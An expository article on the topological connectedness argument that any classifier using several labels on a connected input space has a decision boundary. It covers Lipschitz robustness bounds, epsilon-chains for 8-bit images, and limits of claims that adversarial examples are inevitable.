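# The connectedness argument against perfectly robust classifiers

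## Classifiers, small perturbations and the topology needed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or messages, into a fixed list of labels. The connectedness argument is a short topological argument that if the space of inputs forms a single piece and the classifier uses at least two labels, then there is at least one input whose label can be changed by an arbitrarily small change to that input.

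The argument bears on a practical weakness of classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Biggio and colleagues independently showed in security research that malicious changes to an input could also evade simpler classifiers. Whether the topology explains this weakness, or proves that it has no cure, depends on exactly what "stable", "small" and "a single piece" mean.

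### Images as points, and the distance between them

A digital image is a list of numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels and takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing every byte by 255 turns the image into a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in the cube [0,1]^d with d = 3,072. Image files occupy only a finite grid in this cube, since their values are all multiples of 1/255, but the cube also contains every point between the grid points.

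A "small change" then means a small distance between two points of the cube, usually measured in one of two ways. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the d values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, however many values change. The ℓ2 distance is at least the ℓ∞ distance and at most √d times it, and √d is about 55 when d = 3072. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 moves an image by 1 in both distances. Brightening every value of a grey image by 8/255 moves it 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ but √3072 × 8/255 (about 1.74) in ℓ2.

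The perturbation size ε is the largest change, in a stated distance, that an attacker may make to an image. Its usual value is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a colour channel. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, fixed ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Earlier papers had chosen these values so that an image's true label should survive any change of that size. The 8/255 setting remains the convention, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 catalogued models that use it for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100. However, Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient.

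### Scores and labels

A typical classifier works in two stages, and much confusion about the connectedness argument comes from running them together. The first stage is the score function F, which assigns to an input x one number for each label. In a neural network F is usually continuous, so that a slight change in the image changes the scores slightly. The second stage picks the label with the largest score. The two stages together make up the label map f, the classifier as its user sees it:

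f(x) = the label i for which F_i(x) is largest,

with some fixed rule for ties, such as taking the first label on the list.

Suppose that one image fades gradually into another, and that the score for "cat" falls smoothly from 0.60 to 0.45 while the score for "dog" rises smoothly from 0.40 to 0.55. The label switches from "cat" to "dog" where the scores cross, with no intermediate value. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that have points of a different label arbitrarily near them. As Brau and colleagues put it, the label map is discontinuous there although the score function is continuous. Szegedy and colleagues use the word more loosely when they remark that networks learn "fairly discontinuous" mappings. Their evidence was that a tiny change in the image could change the output a great deal, which can also happen when the score function is continuous but steep.

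To call a change of label a mistake, one needs labels to count as correct. This reference labelling is usually human judgement, extended to altered images as well as natural ones. An adversarial example for an input x is then a second input x′ that meets the following conditions, close to those in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024):

- x′ lies within ε of x;
- the reference labelling gives x and x′ the same label;
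- the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly.

In the textbook, the reference labelling can also give an extra value to inputs that show nothing relevant, such as pure noise. No adversarial example can start or end at such an input.

In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each value of a photograph by at most 0.007 (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). That is about the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale that the network GoogLeNet used. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

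The robustness radius of an input x is the largest distance r such that the classifier gives every input closer than r to x the same label as x. It does not depend on the reference labelling. For example, let x be the brightness of one grey pixel, which the classifier labels "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" from 0.5 upwards. The robustness radius at 0.3 is 0.2. At 0.5 it is zero, because values just under 0.5 get the other label. The decision boundary is exactly the set of inputs with radius zero.

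A large robustness radius does not imply that the classification is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that where a model is confidently wrong, a stability guarantee only ensures that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every input "frog" has an unlimited robustness radius at every input.

### Open sets, continuity and connectedness

The topology involved is modest, and the number line supplies an example of everything in it.

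A set U is open if for every x in U there is a distance r > 0 such that all points of the space closer than r to x also belong to U. In the real line, the interval of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is open. Adding the endpoint 0 makes it no longer open, because there are negative numbers arbitrarily close to 0. Whether a set is open also depends on the space. If the whole space is [0,1], the numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.5 form an open set, because the space has no points to the left of 0. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are each at most a fixed multiple of the other, so they produce the same open sets in the cube. Any result that follows from open sets alone therefore holds for both, but robustness radii depend on which distance is used.

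A map is continuous if, for every open set V of outputs, the inputs mapped into V form an open set. In terms of distances, this means that for any input and any positive tolerance, small enough changes to the input change the output by less than that tolerance. Squaring is continuous on the line. For example, the outputs between 1 and 4 come from the inputs between 1 and 2 and those between −2 and −1, which together form an open set. The step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise is not continuous. The outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 come from the numbers from 0 upwards, and that set is not open because it contains 0 but no numbers just below it.

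In a discrete set, every point is an open set by itself. The whole numbers are discrete. For example, the open interval from 0.5 to 1.5 contains only the whole number 1, so {1} is open among the whole numbers. The set consisting of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not discrete, because every open interval around 0 contains other members of the set. A finite list of labels is naturally treated as discrete, with any two different labels at distance 1, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck".

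A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets with no point in common. The interval [0,1] is connected. The union of [0,1] and [2,3] is not, because each interval is open within that union, since every point of one is at least 1 away from every point of the other. A space can also be disconnected without a visible gap. The rational numbers (fractions) are dense in the line, but √2 is not rational, so the rationals below √2 and those above it are two open sets that split the space.

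A function is locally constant if every point has a neighbourhood on which the function is constant. Take the number line with 0 removed, and let the function be −1 on the negative numbers and +1 on the positive ones. For any x, the function has the same value at every point within distance |x| of x, so it is locally constant but not constant. No single distance works for all points, because |x| can be arbitrarily small. If 0 is put back, the function cannot be locally constant at 0, whatever value it is given there.

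### Why continuity of the label map means stability

For a map into a discrete set, "continuous" and "locally constant" are the same property, and the whole argument turns on this.

Suppose first that the label map f is continuous, and let x be any input. Because the labels are discrete, the set containing only f(x) is open. By continuity, the set of inputs with label f(x) is also open, and it contains x. So there is some r > 0 such that every input closer than r to x has label f(x), which is what it means for f to be locally constant.

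Now suppose that f is locally constant. Let V be any set of labels and x any input whose label is in V. Every point in some neighbourhood of x has the same label as x, so f maps that neighbourhood into V. This holds for every such x, so the set of inputs that f maps into V is open, and f is therefore continuous.

The reason is easier to see in terms of distances. Continuity usually allows small changes in the output, but different labels are at distance 1 from each other, so an output that must stay within 1/2 of "cat" has to be "cat".

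The label map is therefore continuous at an input exactly when the robustness radius there is positive, and it is continuous everywhere exactly when there is no decision boundary. The theorem is that on a connected space, only constant label maps are continuous everywhere. Continuity requires only that each radius be positive, so a radius of one billionth is enough, even though an 8-bit image file could not represent so small a change.

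### From a score gap to a robustness radius

For a usable size, one needs to know how fast the scores can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for a function g if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is the chosen distance. On the line, the function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, and x² has Lipschitz constant 2 on [0,1]. The square root has none on [0,1], since it rises ever more steeply towards 0, though it is continuous. The implication runs only the other way: every function with a Lipschitz constant is continuous. For this reason Brau and colleagues warn that no non-constant classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense, and that the common phrase "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the score function.

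With two labels, let g(x) = F_1(x) − F_2(x) be the gap between the scores, so that the classifier chooses the first label where g is positive and the second where it is negative. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L and that g(x) > 0. For any x′ closer to x than g(x)/L,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L · d(x, x′) > g(x) − L · g(x)/L = 0,

so x′ gets the same label. The negative case is the mirror image. The robustness radius at x is therefore at least |g(x)|/L. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* states the same bound as a guarantee that a correctly labelled input has no adversarial example nearer than this.

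If g(x) = 0.3 and L = 2, the radius is at least 0.15. The strength of this guarantee depends on which distance is used to define L. For ℓ∞, 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the conventional 8/255. For ℓ2, the guarantee covers ℓ2 changes below 0.15, which implies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.15/√3072, about 0.0027, less than one intensity step in an 8-bit image.

A linear score gap shows where the difference comes from. If each of the 3,072 values has a weight of size 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is about 0.55 in ℓ2 (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and about 30.7 in ℓ∞ (the sum of their sizes). A gap of 0.3 then gives a radius of about 0.54 in ℓ2 and under 0.01 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is so much smaller because many tiny changes, each in the unfavourable direction, add up. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this effect was the main cause of adversarial examples.

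For more than two labels, the gap between the largest and second-largest scores replaces |g(x)|, and L must be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between two scores. If L is instead a Lipschitz constant for the whole score function, with ℓ2 distances for both inputs and scores, Brau and colleagues divide the gap by √2 · L. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the general case, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a finer version with a separate constant for each competing label.

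These are all lower bounds, and often loose ones. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually one that is far too large, which shrinks the guaranteed radius without changing the true one. Training can push the scores apart and careful design can keep L small, but neither helps at an input where g is exactly zero, because the bound there is zero for every L.

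## The theorem, its proof and its version for digital images

Once a classifier uses two labels on a connected space, some input has robustness radius zero. This holds whatever the scores are and however the designers trained the classifier, because of a standard theorem of topology:

Let X be a connected space and let f be a continuous map from X to a discrete set. Then f is constant.

In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) state the theorem for classifiers whose inputs fill a cube. In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task itself*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) note the equivalent fact that a two-label classifier can be stable everywhere only on a disconnected space.

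### The proof from open sets

Let a be one of the labels that f uses. Let A be the set of inputs with label a, and B the set of inputs with any other label. Since f is continuous and every subset of a discrete set is open, A and B are both open. They are disjoint and together make up X, since f gives each input exactly one label. If f used a second label, B would not be empty, and A and B would split X into two non-empty open sets, which is impossible because X is connected. So B is empty, and every input has label a.

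The proof uses no distance, dimension or score function, so it applies equally to a neural network, a decision tree or a table of human judgements. The theorem holds only for connected spaces. If X splits into two disjoint non-empty open sets, the map that is 0 on one and 1 on the other is continuous but not constant. *Metric characterization of connectedness for topological spaces* (2014) lists the condition that every continuous map from X to {0, 1} is constant as equivalent to connectedness.

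For images, it remains to check that the cube [0,1]^d is connected. Suppose first that two disjoint open sets A and B cover the interval [0,1], and that 0 belongs to A. Let s be the largest number in the interval such that every number below s belongs to A. If s belonged to B, then some numbers just below s would also belong to B, because B is open, but those numbers belong to A. So s belongs to A. If s were less than 1, then numbers just above s would also belong to A, because A is open, and s would not be the largest. So s = 1 and B is empty. Now suppose that two non-empty, disjoint open sets cover the cube. The straight segment from a point in one to a point in the other stays inside the cube, so the two sets would also split the segment. This is impossible because the segment is a copy of [0,1].

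### A boundary point on every path

The proof from open sets does not indicate where an input with radius zero lies. For a classifier with continuous scores, a second proof does. Take an image x that the classifier labels "cat" and an image y that it labels "dog", and fade one into the other along the path

γ(t) = (1 − t)x + ty, for t from 0 to 1.

With two labels, the score gap g = F_cat − F_dog is positive at x and negative at y, unless the scores are already tied at one of those points. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere between. In the cat-to-dog fade described earlier, the gap goes from 0.20 to −0.10. If it changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero two thirds of the way along, where both scores are 0.50.

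The gap might touch zero and rise again without any change of label, so a zero of the gap need not be a boundary point. To find a point that is on the boundary, let t* be the greatest lower bound of the values of t at which the label is not "cat". Every earlier point on the path has the label "cat", and a point with another label lies either at t* itself or arbitrarily soon after it. The image γ(t*) is therefore on the decision boundary. This choice of t* works for any label map, even one whose scores are not continuous.

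With more than two labels, the proof should use the gap between the score for "cat" and the highest score among all the other labels. This gap is continuous because the maximum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The gap between "cat" and "dog" alone is not enough, because it can be zero without a tie for the top score. For example, the scores halfway along the path might be 0.3 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.4 for "fox".

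Anyone who can query the classifier can close in on a boundary point by repeatedly checking the label at the midpoint of the path and keeping a half whose ends have different labels. After twenty halvings, less than a millionth of the original path remains.

Besides the straight fade, a cube of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many paths from x to y that meet only at x and y, and each of them crosses the boundary. If x and y both have positive radius, these crossings are all different, so the boundary contains infinitely many points. Without this condition, the boundary can be a single point. For example, if a classifier labels one particular image "dog" and every other image "cat", its only boundary point is the "dog" image, and every other image has a radius equal to its distance from that one.

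### What topological robustness captures

The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it. It consists of the points that have a whole neighbourhood in the set. For a classifier with labels 1 to k, the set of inputs with positive radius is therefore

R = int f⁻¹(1) ∪ int f⁻¹(2) ∪ … ∪ int f⁻¹(k),

where f⁻¹(i) is the region of inputs with label i and "int" stands for interior. Everything outside R is decision boundary. On a connected space R is the whole space only if f is constant. Otherwise it can be almost everything, as with the single "dog" image, or nothing at all. If a label depends on whether the first pixel value is a rational number, inputs of both labels lie in every neighbourhood and no input is robust.

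*Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) builds a formal logic on this idea. In 1944 McKinsey and Tarski used the interior to interpret "necessarily" in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Pichler and Tagliaferri read the same operator as "robustly". If φ is a statement such as "the classifier labels this image an 8", then "robustly φ" is true at an image exactly when the image lies in the interior of the set where φ is true.

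It follows that a statement that holds robustly also holds, because the interior of a set is part of the set. The fact that it holds robustly is itself robust, because the interior is open. But a statement can hold without holding robustly. The paper's example is a handwritten 5 that may be labeled correctly but is so close to a 3 that a slight change might alter the label.

The logic's notion of robustness is weak because it requires only that some neighbourhood exist, no matter how small. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a stop-sign detector that outputs "yes" when a continuous score exceeds 0.9. Because the score is continuous, the images scoring above 0.9 form an open set. Every "yes" is therefore robust in the topological sense, however badly the network has learned its task. This does not conflict with the constancy theorem, because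 every boundary image scores exactly 0.9 and is labelled "no". If the detector also answered "yes" at 0.9, the boundary images would be labelled "yes" instead.

Pichler and Tagliaferri respond by changing which sets of images count as open. A person marks the examples of a class that are clear enough that their label should be stable, and they then take the smallest family of open sets that includes the marked regions. Making every set open would be no use, because every classification would then be robust. In one example, the images are five handwritten 8s and three 7s, and the person marks three of the 8s. The only open sets are then the empty set, the set of three marked images and the set of all eight images.

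This small space is connected because its two non-empty open sets overlap, so the constancy theorem applies. The three marked 8s are robust. The other two 8s and all the 7s are on the boundary, since their only neighbourhood is the whole collection, which contains both digits.

The paper also defines a conditional, "φ robustly implies ψ", which is true when φ holds robustly somewhere and ψ holds wherever φ holds robustly. In this example, "it is an 8" robustly implies "it has two clear circles", although the two unmarked 8s lack them. "It is a 7" robustly implies nothing, because no 7 is robust.

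To apply their logic in practice, Pichler and Tagliaferri propose training a classifier with separate labels for robust and ordinary examples, so that it learns a core region inside each class. They work their examples by hand rather than with a trained network, and leave for later work the question of how robust a classification is. Their logic makes it possible to state precisely where a classifier should be stable, but they have not yet given evidence that a trained one will be stable there.

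### Image files and the chain version

One objection to the argument is that digital images do not form a connected space. The number of possible CIFAR-10 files is finite (256^3072), and any two different files differ by at least one level, or 1/255, in some value. No other file lies within a distance smaller than 1/255 of a given file, so each file is an open set by itself. Every label map on the files is therefore continuous, and every file has a robustness radius of at least 1/255.

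The objection is correct, and the constancy theorem implies nothing about a classifier that only receives image files. But the remaining stability is of little use, because it protects a file only against changes too small for any file to record. Attackers are conventionally allowed to change each value by up to eight levels. A version of the theorem that does not require a connected space covers changes of that size.

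An ε-chain is a finite sequence of inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each lies within ε of the next. Suppose that any two inputs within ε of each other have the same label. Then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ),

so the whole chain has one label. If an ε-chain joins every pair of inputs, the classifier is constant. The proof uses no limits and no open sets, and works just as well on a finite set.

If ε-chains do not join every pair of inputs, they divide the inputs into clusters. As *Notes on metrics, measures, and dimensions* explains, being joined by an ε-chain is an equivalence relation, so each input belongs to exactly one cluster and no permitted step leads out of it. A classifier that is robust at size ε can give different clusters different labels, but it must give all inputs in the same cluster the same label.

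Hornischer proves this for any yes-or-no behaviour of an AI model, and observes that the proof can replace distance with any relation of "relevantly similar", provided chains of similar inputs connect the whole space. These can include chains of images that people cannot tell apart. Hornischer compares the proof to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot by noon. If feeling cold always put the person in a position to know it, and such knowledge required feeling cold a millisecond later too, the person would still feel cold at noon.

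For 8-bit images, a chain of at most 32 steps connects any two images of the same dimensions, and no step is longer than 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each step moves every colour value eight levels towards its target, or all the way if it is closer than that. The largest possible change, from 0 to 255, takes 31 steps of eight levels and one of seven. Every image along the way is a valid 8-bit image. Because all the values move at once, the limit of 32 steps holds for any number of pixels. Even a ten-megapixel photograph of a frog is at most 32 steps from a photograph of a truck with the same dimensions.

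A classifier that is robust at size 8/255 on every possible 8-bit image therefore gives all of them the same label. If a classifier labels the frog and the truck differently, two neighbouring images somewhere along the chain must also have different labels, although they differ by at most eight levels in any value. Five further queries are enough to find such a pair, because each query halves the part of the chain known to contain one, from 32 steps to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

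Other perturbation sizes change only the number of steps. At 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ size for ImageNet, 64 steps suffice. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes of at most 0.5, changing all 3,072 values by up to two levels at a time, an ℓ2 step of at most about 0.43, joins any two images in at most 128 steps. In ℓ2 the number of steps grows with the size of the image, because the distance from black to white is √d. But the conclusion requires only that some chain exists, and on the full grid of files one exists whenever ε is at least 1/255. Only constant classifiers are then robust on every file, whereas every classifier is if ε is smaller.

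The result depends heavily on the condition "on every possible image." Most files on the grid look like noise, and the middle of the chain from frog to truck consists of blends that nobody would confidently call a frog or a truck. A classifier can fail on such images and still be robust at every photograph its users care about.

### Some radius everywhere, or one radius everywhere

The constancy theorem rules out having a positive radius at every input, even if the radii differ between inputs. The chain version rules out having a single radius ε that works for all inputs. Having a single radius is the stronger property, and on the rational numbers a classifier can lack it while still having a positive radius at every input.

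The earlier split of the rationals at √2 gives a classifier that labels numbers below the cut "low" and those above it "high". The robustness radius at each number is its distance from √2, which is never zero, so the label map is continuous even though it uses two labels. But the radii have no positive lower bound. At 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414, the first decimal approximations to √2, they are about 0.014, 0.004 and 0.0002, and they continue to shrink towards zero as the approximations improve.

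The rationals are disconnected, so the constancy theorem does not apply to them, but the chain version does. For any ε > 0, one can go from 1 to 2 in rational steps no longer than ε, and one of those steps must cross √2 and change the label. A classifier on the rationals can thus have a positive radius at every point, but no single positive radius works at every point unless the classifier is constant.

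The theorem relies on a general property called uniform connectedness. A map is uniformly continuous if, for each output tolerance, there is a single radius such that moving any input by less than that radius changes the output by less than the tolerance. If the outputs are labels, with different labels at distance 1, this means that there is a single radius within which no change to any input changes its label. A space is uniformly connected if every uniformly continuous map from it to such a set of labels is constant.

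Equivalently, ε-chains join every pair of points for every ε > 0. *Weakly Chained Spaces* (2020) calls this property "chain connected". The chain version gives one direction of the equivalence. For the other, suppose that for some ε no ε-chain joins x to y. Assign the label 0 to every point that an ε-chain from x can reach, and 1 to all other points. Two points within ε of each other get the same label, so this map is uniformly continuous, but it is not constant. Every connected space is uniformly connected, but some uniformly connected spaces, such as the rationals, are not connected.

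The stop-sign detector has the same pattern on one side of its boundary. Each "yes" image has a positive radius, but the radius shrinks towards zero as the score falls towards 0.9. If one fixed ε protected every "yes" image, no "no" image could lie within ε of a "yes" image, so the same ε would protect every "no" image too, and the detector would be constant on the cube. Hornischer concludes that requiring the same radius at every input is too strong a definition of robustness, and that requiring only some positive radius at each input is too weak. As a possible middle way, Hornischer suggests counting an input's label as robust when inputs drawn at random, with closer ones more likely, have a high enough probability of sharing that label, say above 0.7.

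On a compact space, which for sets of images means a closed and bounded set, if every input has a positive radius within which the label stays the same, then a single radius works for all inputs. *A beginner's guide to analysis on metric spaces* states that connectedness and chain connectedness are equivalent on such spaces. To see why a single radius exists, suppose that every input has a positive radius but no radius works for all. Then for each positive whole number n there are inputs xₙ and yₙ that are less than 1/n apart and have different labels. Because the set is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the xₙ converges to an input x in the set, and the matching yₙ also converge to x. But x has a positive radius, so far enough along the subsequence xₙ and yₙ both have the label of x, which is a contradiction. The proof fails for the rationals because the limit can be √2, which is not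 rational.

The chain version also gives a third proof of the constancy theorem on the cube. The cube is closed and bounded, so if every image in it had a positive radius, some radius r would work for all of them. One could then divide the straight line between any two images into steps shorter than r, and every image on the line would have the same label.

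## What the theorem does not show about adversarial examples

The constancy theorem shows that any classifier with two or more labels on the cube has a decision boundary. The conclusion that adversarial examples are inevitable requires two further premises: that the boundary passes within ε of inputs that actually occur, and that the change of label there is an error by the reference labelling. The topological argument establishes neither premise. It also doesn't show that an attacker can find such a point, which is necessary for practical harm.

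### A boundary far from the data

Let the input space be [0,1], and suppose that inputs occur only in [0, 0.4], where the correct label is "low", and in [0.6, 1], where it is "high". A classifier labels inputs below 0.5 "low" and all others "high". The interval [0,1] is connected, so the theorem applies, and the label map is discontinuous at 0.5. But every input that occurs lies at least 0.1 from 0.5, so an attacker who can change inputs only by less than 0.1 cannot change any of their labels.

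If the cut moves to 0.41, the classifier still labels every input that occurs correctly, there is still exactly one boundary point, and each label still occupies one interval. But the radius at 0.4 falls to 0.01. If the data spread evenly over their two intervals, an attacker with ε = 0.03 can change the label of every input between 0.38 and 0.4, or 2.5% of all inputs that occur. The theorem holds for both cuts, so it cannot explain why one classifier is more fragile than the other.

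The theorem also does not show where the boundary point lies when a photograph of a frog fades into one of a truck. It could be right beside the frog photograph or among the blends in the middle.

### When a change of label is an error

Suppose that an attacker changes x into x′. Write f for the classifier's label map and c for the reference labelling. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack that researchers had been using side by side:

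- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The constancy theorem establishes only prediction changes, since its proof does not use c. Diochnos and colleagues need two assumptions to conclude that a prediction change is an error. "Initial correctness" means that f(x) = c(x), and "truth proximity" means that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ close to x.

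The definitions can give different results even on the line, for example if the classifier cuts at 0.5 as before but the reference labelling switches from "low" to "high" at 0.55.

| Attacker's change | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.52 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.40 to 0.56 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 to 0.54 | no | no | yes |

Only the move from 0.40 to 0.52 produces an adversarial example in the sense used so far. At 0.56 the classifier outputs "high" and is correct. At 0.54 it is wrong, but because the reference label changed and its output did not.

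*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the true label or leads outside the set of inputs that the classifier is meant to handle. The reference labelling itself therefore has no adversarial examples. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses a probabilistic version, in which an altered input can be adversarial only if the original label is still its most probable label under the data distribution.

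Truth proximity cannot hold everywhere if the reference labelling also uses two labels on a connected space, because the constancy theorem then implies that this labelling has a boundary too. A classifier that agreed with the reference labelling at every input would never make a mistake, but it would still have inputs with radius zero. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that a classifier misclassifies any input.

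*Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives an extra reference value to inputs that contain nothing relevant, which leaves the classifier even more room to avoid adversarial examples. If all the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 in the two-interval example had this value, the classifier would have a boundary but no adversarial examples for any ε.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassification. They compared the three on a simple problem, learning rules that require certain bits of an input to be 1, and found that the resulting measures of robustness could differ significantly. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that one usually cannot measure the error-region version because the altered inputs are unlabelled, and adopts the corrupted-instance version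 instead. Most experiments on images do much the same, keeping ε small and assuming truth proximity without checking it.

### Whether the vision task forces instability

Turnbull and Čevora argue that the computer vision task makes instability unavoidable for any model. They give three reasons: images have symmetries, such as keeping their label when shifted; the answer must be one of a list of categories; and the task treats a picture as if it were the thing depicted. The topological argument is part of the second reason.

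In the paper's appendix, a classifier is stable if it is locally constant. In the main text, a classifier is formally unstable if, for every ε > 0, some input has a differently labelled input within ε of it. These definitions are not exact opposites, since the classifier that splits the rationals at √2 is both stable and formally unstable. On a compact space such as the cube, a classifier is stable exactly when it is not formally unstable.

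The claim that formal instability occurs in any classification problem with finitely many labels is too broad. A classifier that gives every point in [0,1] one label and every point in [2,3] another is a counterexample.

The main text also states the theorem for compact input spaces, but the theorem requires a connected space. A space of two points is compact, and a classifier that gives each point its own label is continuous and labels every point. The data in the earlier example, [0, 0.4] together with [0.6, 1], also form a compact set on which a two-label classifier is continuous. The appendix uses connectedness, and its argument is correct.

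For practical purposes, Turnbull and Čevora introduce computational instability, which counts only label changes within an ε larger than some minimum resolution. They consider neither kind of instability a problem if the unstable region is small enough in volume that a randomly picked input is unlikely to fall in it. But photographs are not random points of the cube, so a region of tiny volume could contain all of them. A large region could also contain no data, as in the two-interval example, where the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 takes up a fifth of the space.

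### How much volume lies near a boundary

Turnbull and Čevora then argue that the unstable volume vanishes as the resolution of images grows. They start from an image close to the boundary. Shifting, reflecting or rotating it should not change its label, so each transformed copy may also be close to the boundary. An image with k colour values has on the order of k² such copies. Around each copy they place an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, whose volume is

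π^(k/2) · ε^k / Γ(k/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The denominator grows so fast that the total volume of k² balls tends to zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, with k = 3072 and ε = 0.5, one ball has a volume below 10^−4390, while k² is only about 10^7.

This calculation covers the copies of one point, but a boundary usually contains infinitely many points that are not copies of each other. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge that one would have to add up the volumes of the balls around all of them, but argue that one can still reason from the ratio for a single point because the whole cube has volume 1. That does not follow, and a very simple classifier is a counterexample.

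Let the classifier look only at the first colour value, x₁, and cut at x₁ = 1/2. An input is within ε of the boundary exactly when x₁ is within ε of 1/2, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. These inputs form a slab of thickness 2ε that stretches across the whole cube in the other d − 1 directions. For ε up to 1/2, its volume is

2ε × 1^(d−1) = 2ε

in every dimension. At ε = 8/255 the slab takes up about 6.3% of the cube, whether the images are thumbnails or ten-megapixel photographs. At ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10, it fills the cube, although a single ball of that radius has almost no volume.

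Unlike a cut on a single value, a classifier that calls an image "bright" when the average of all its values is at least 1/2 respects symmetries of images, because shifting, reflecting or rotating the image leaves the average unchanged. For images drawn uniformly from the cube with d = 3072, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so nearly all the images lie within 8/255 of the boundary in ℓ∞. This share rises towards 1 as d grows, a simple case of concentration of measure. In ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, the share stays at about 92% as d grows.

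Turnbull and Čevora also suspect that classifiers of graphs (networks of nodes and links) are more vulnerable, because the number of symmetries can then be as large as k!, and the total volume of k! balls no longer vanishes. However, the balls may overlap, so this total is only an upper limit on the volume they cover, and its growth does not show that they cover much.

For small ε, the size of a smooth boundary, measured in one dimension fewer than the space, determines the volume near it. For the cut at x₁ = 1/2, this size is 1 whatever the dimension of the space. The relation between size and volume goes back to a formula that Weyl found in 1939. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) use it to measure the boundaries of trained networks. They draw random inputs and check whether a fast attack can change the label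 within a short distance. On two collections of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10, they found that convolutional networks, the type designed for images, were more accurate when their boundaries were smaller. This pattern was less consistent for non-convolutional networks.

### Remedies and the attacker's search

Turnbull and Čevora recommend higher image resolution, contextual information about each image, exhaustive labelling of the training data, and limits on attackers' access to the system. None of these measures removes the boundary, but some are relevant to the argument's other premises.

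The slab undermines the mathematical argument for higher resolution, which depends on the vanishing volume. Exhaustive labelling helps settle what counts as an error. If an image shows both a cat and a dog but the data allow only one label, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" has not clearly made a mistake. Context could distinguish things that look alike in a cropped picture, such as a wing and an ear. That resemblance may explain how a classifier could take a pig for an airliner.

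The argument for limiting access is that adversarial examples are not a problem in themselves, and the practical trouble comes from attackers being able to find them. The halving search described earlier finds some boundary point in a few steps, but that point may be a blend far from any photograph. To find a boundary point within ε of a given photograph, an attacker has to search over directions, which usually takes either access to the network's internals or a large number of queries.

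A cap on queries makes this search harder, but an attacker can still build a similar network, find an adversarial example for it and try the same image on the real target. This attack relies on the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples can carry over from one network to another.

### The shape of real decision regions

Experiments on trained networks have examined both the overall shape of a label's region and the distance from real images to its boundary, which are separate properties. In the two-interval example, moving the cut from 0.5 to 0.41 leaves each label's region a single interval but changes the smallest radius at a data point by a factor of ten.

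In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the images a network assigns to one label form a connected region. They published the work in 2018 as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*. Their method tries the straight path between two images with the same label. If the midpoint has a different label, the method moves it to a nearby point with the original label and repeats the procedure on each half.

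The path-finding method was applied to CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. Each pair included a real image. Depending on the setting, the second image was another real image with the same label, an image of another class altered to receive that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The method found a path between the two images every time, though it checked the labels only at sampled points along each path.

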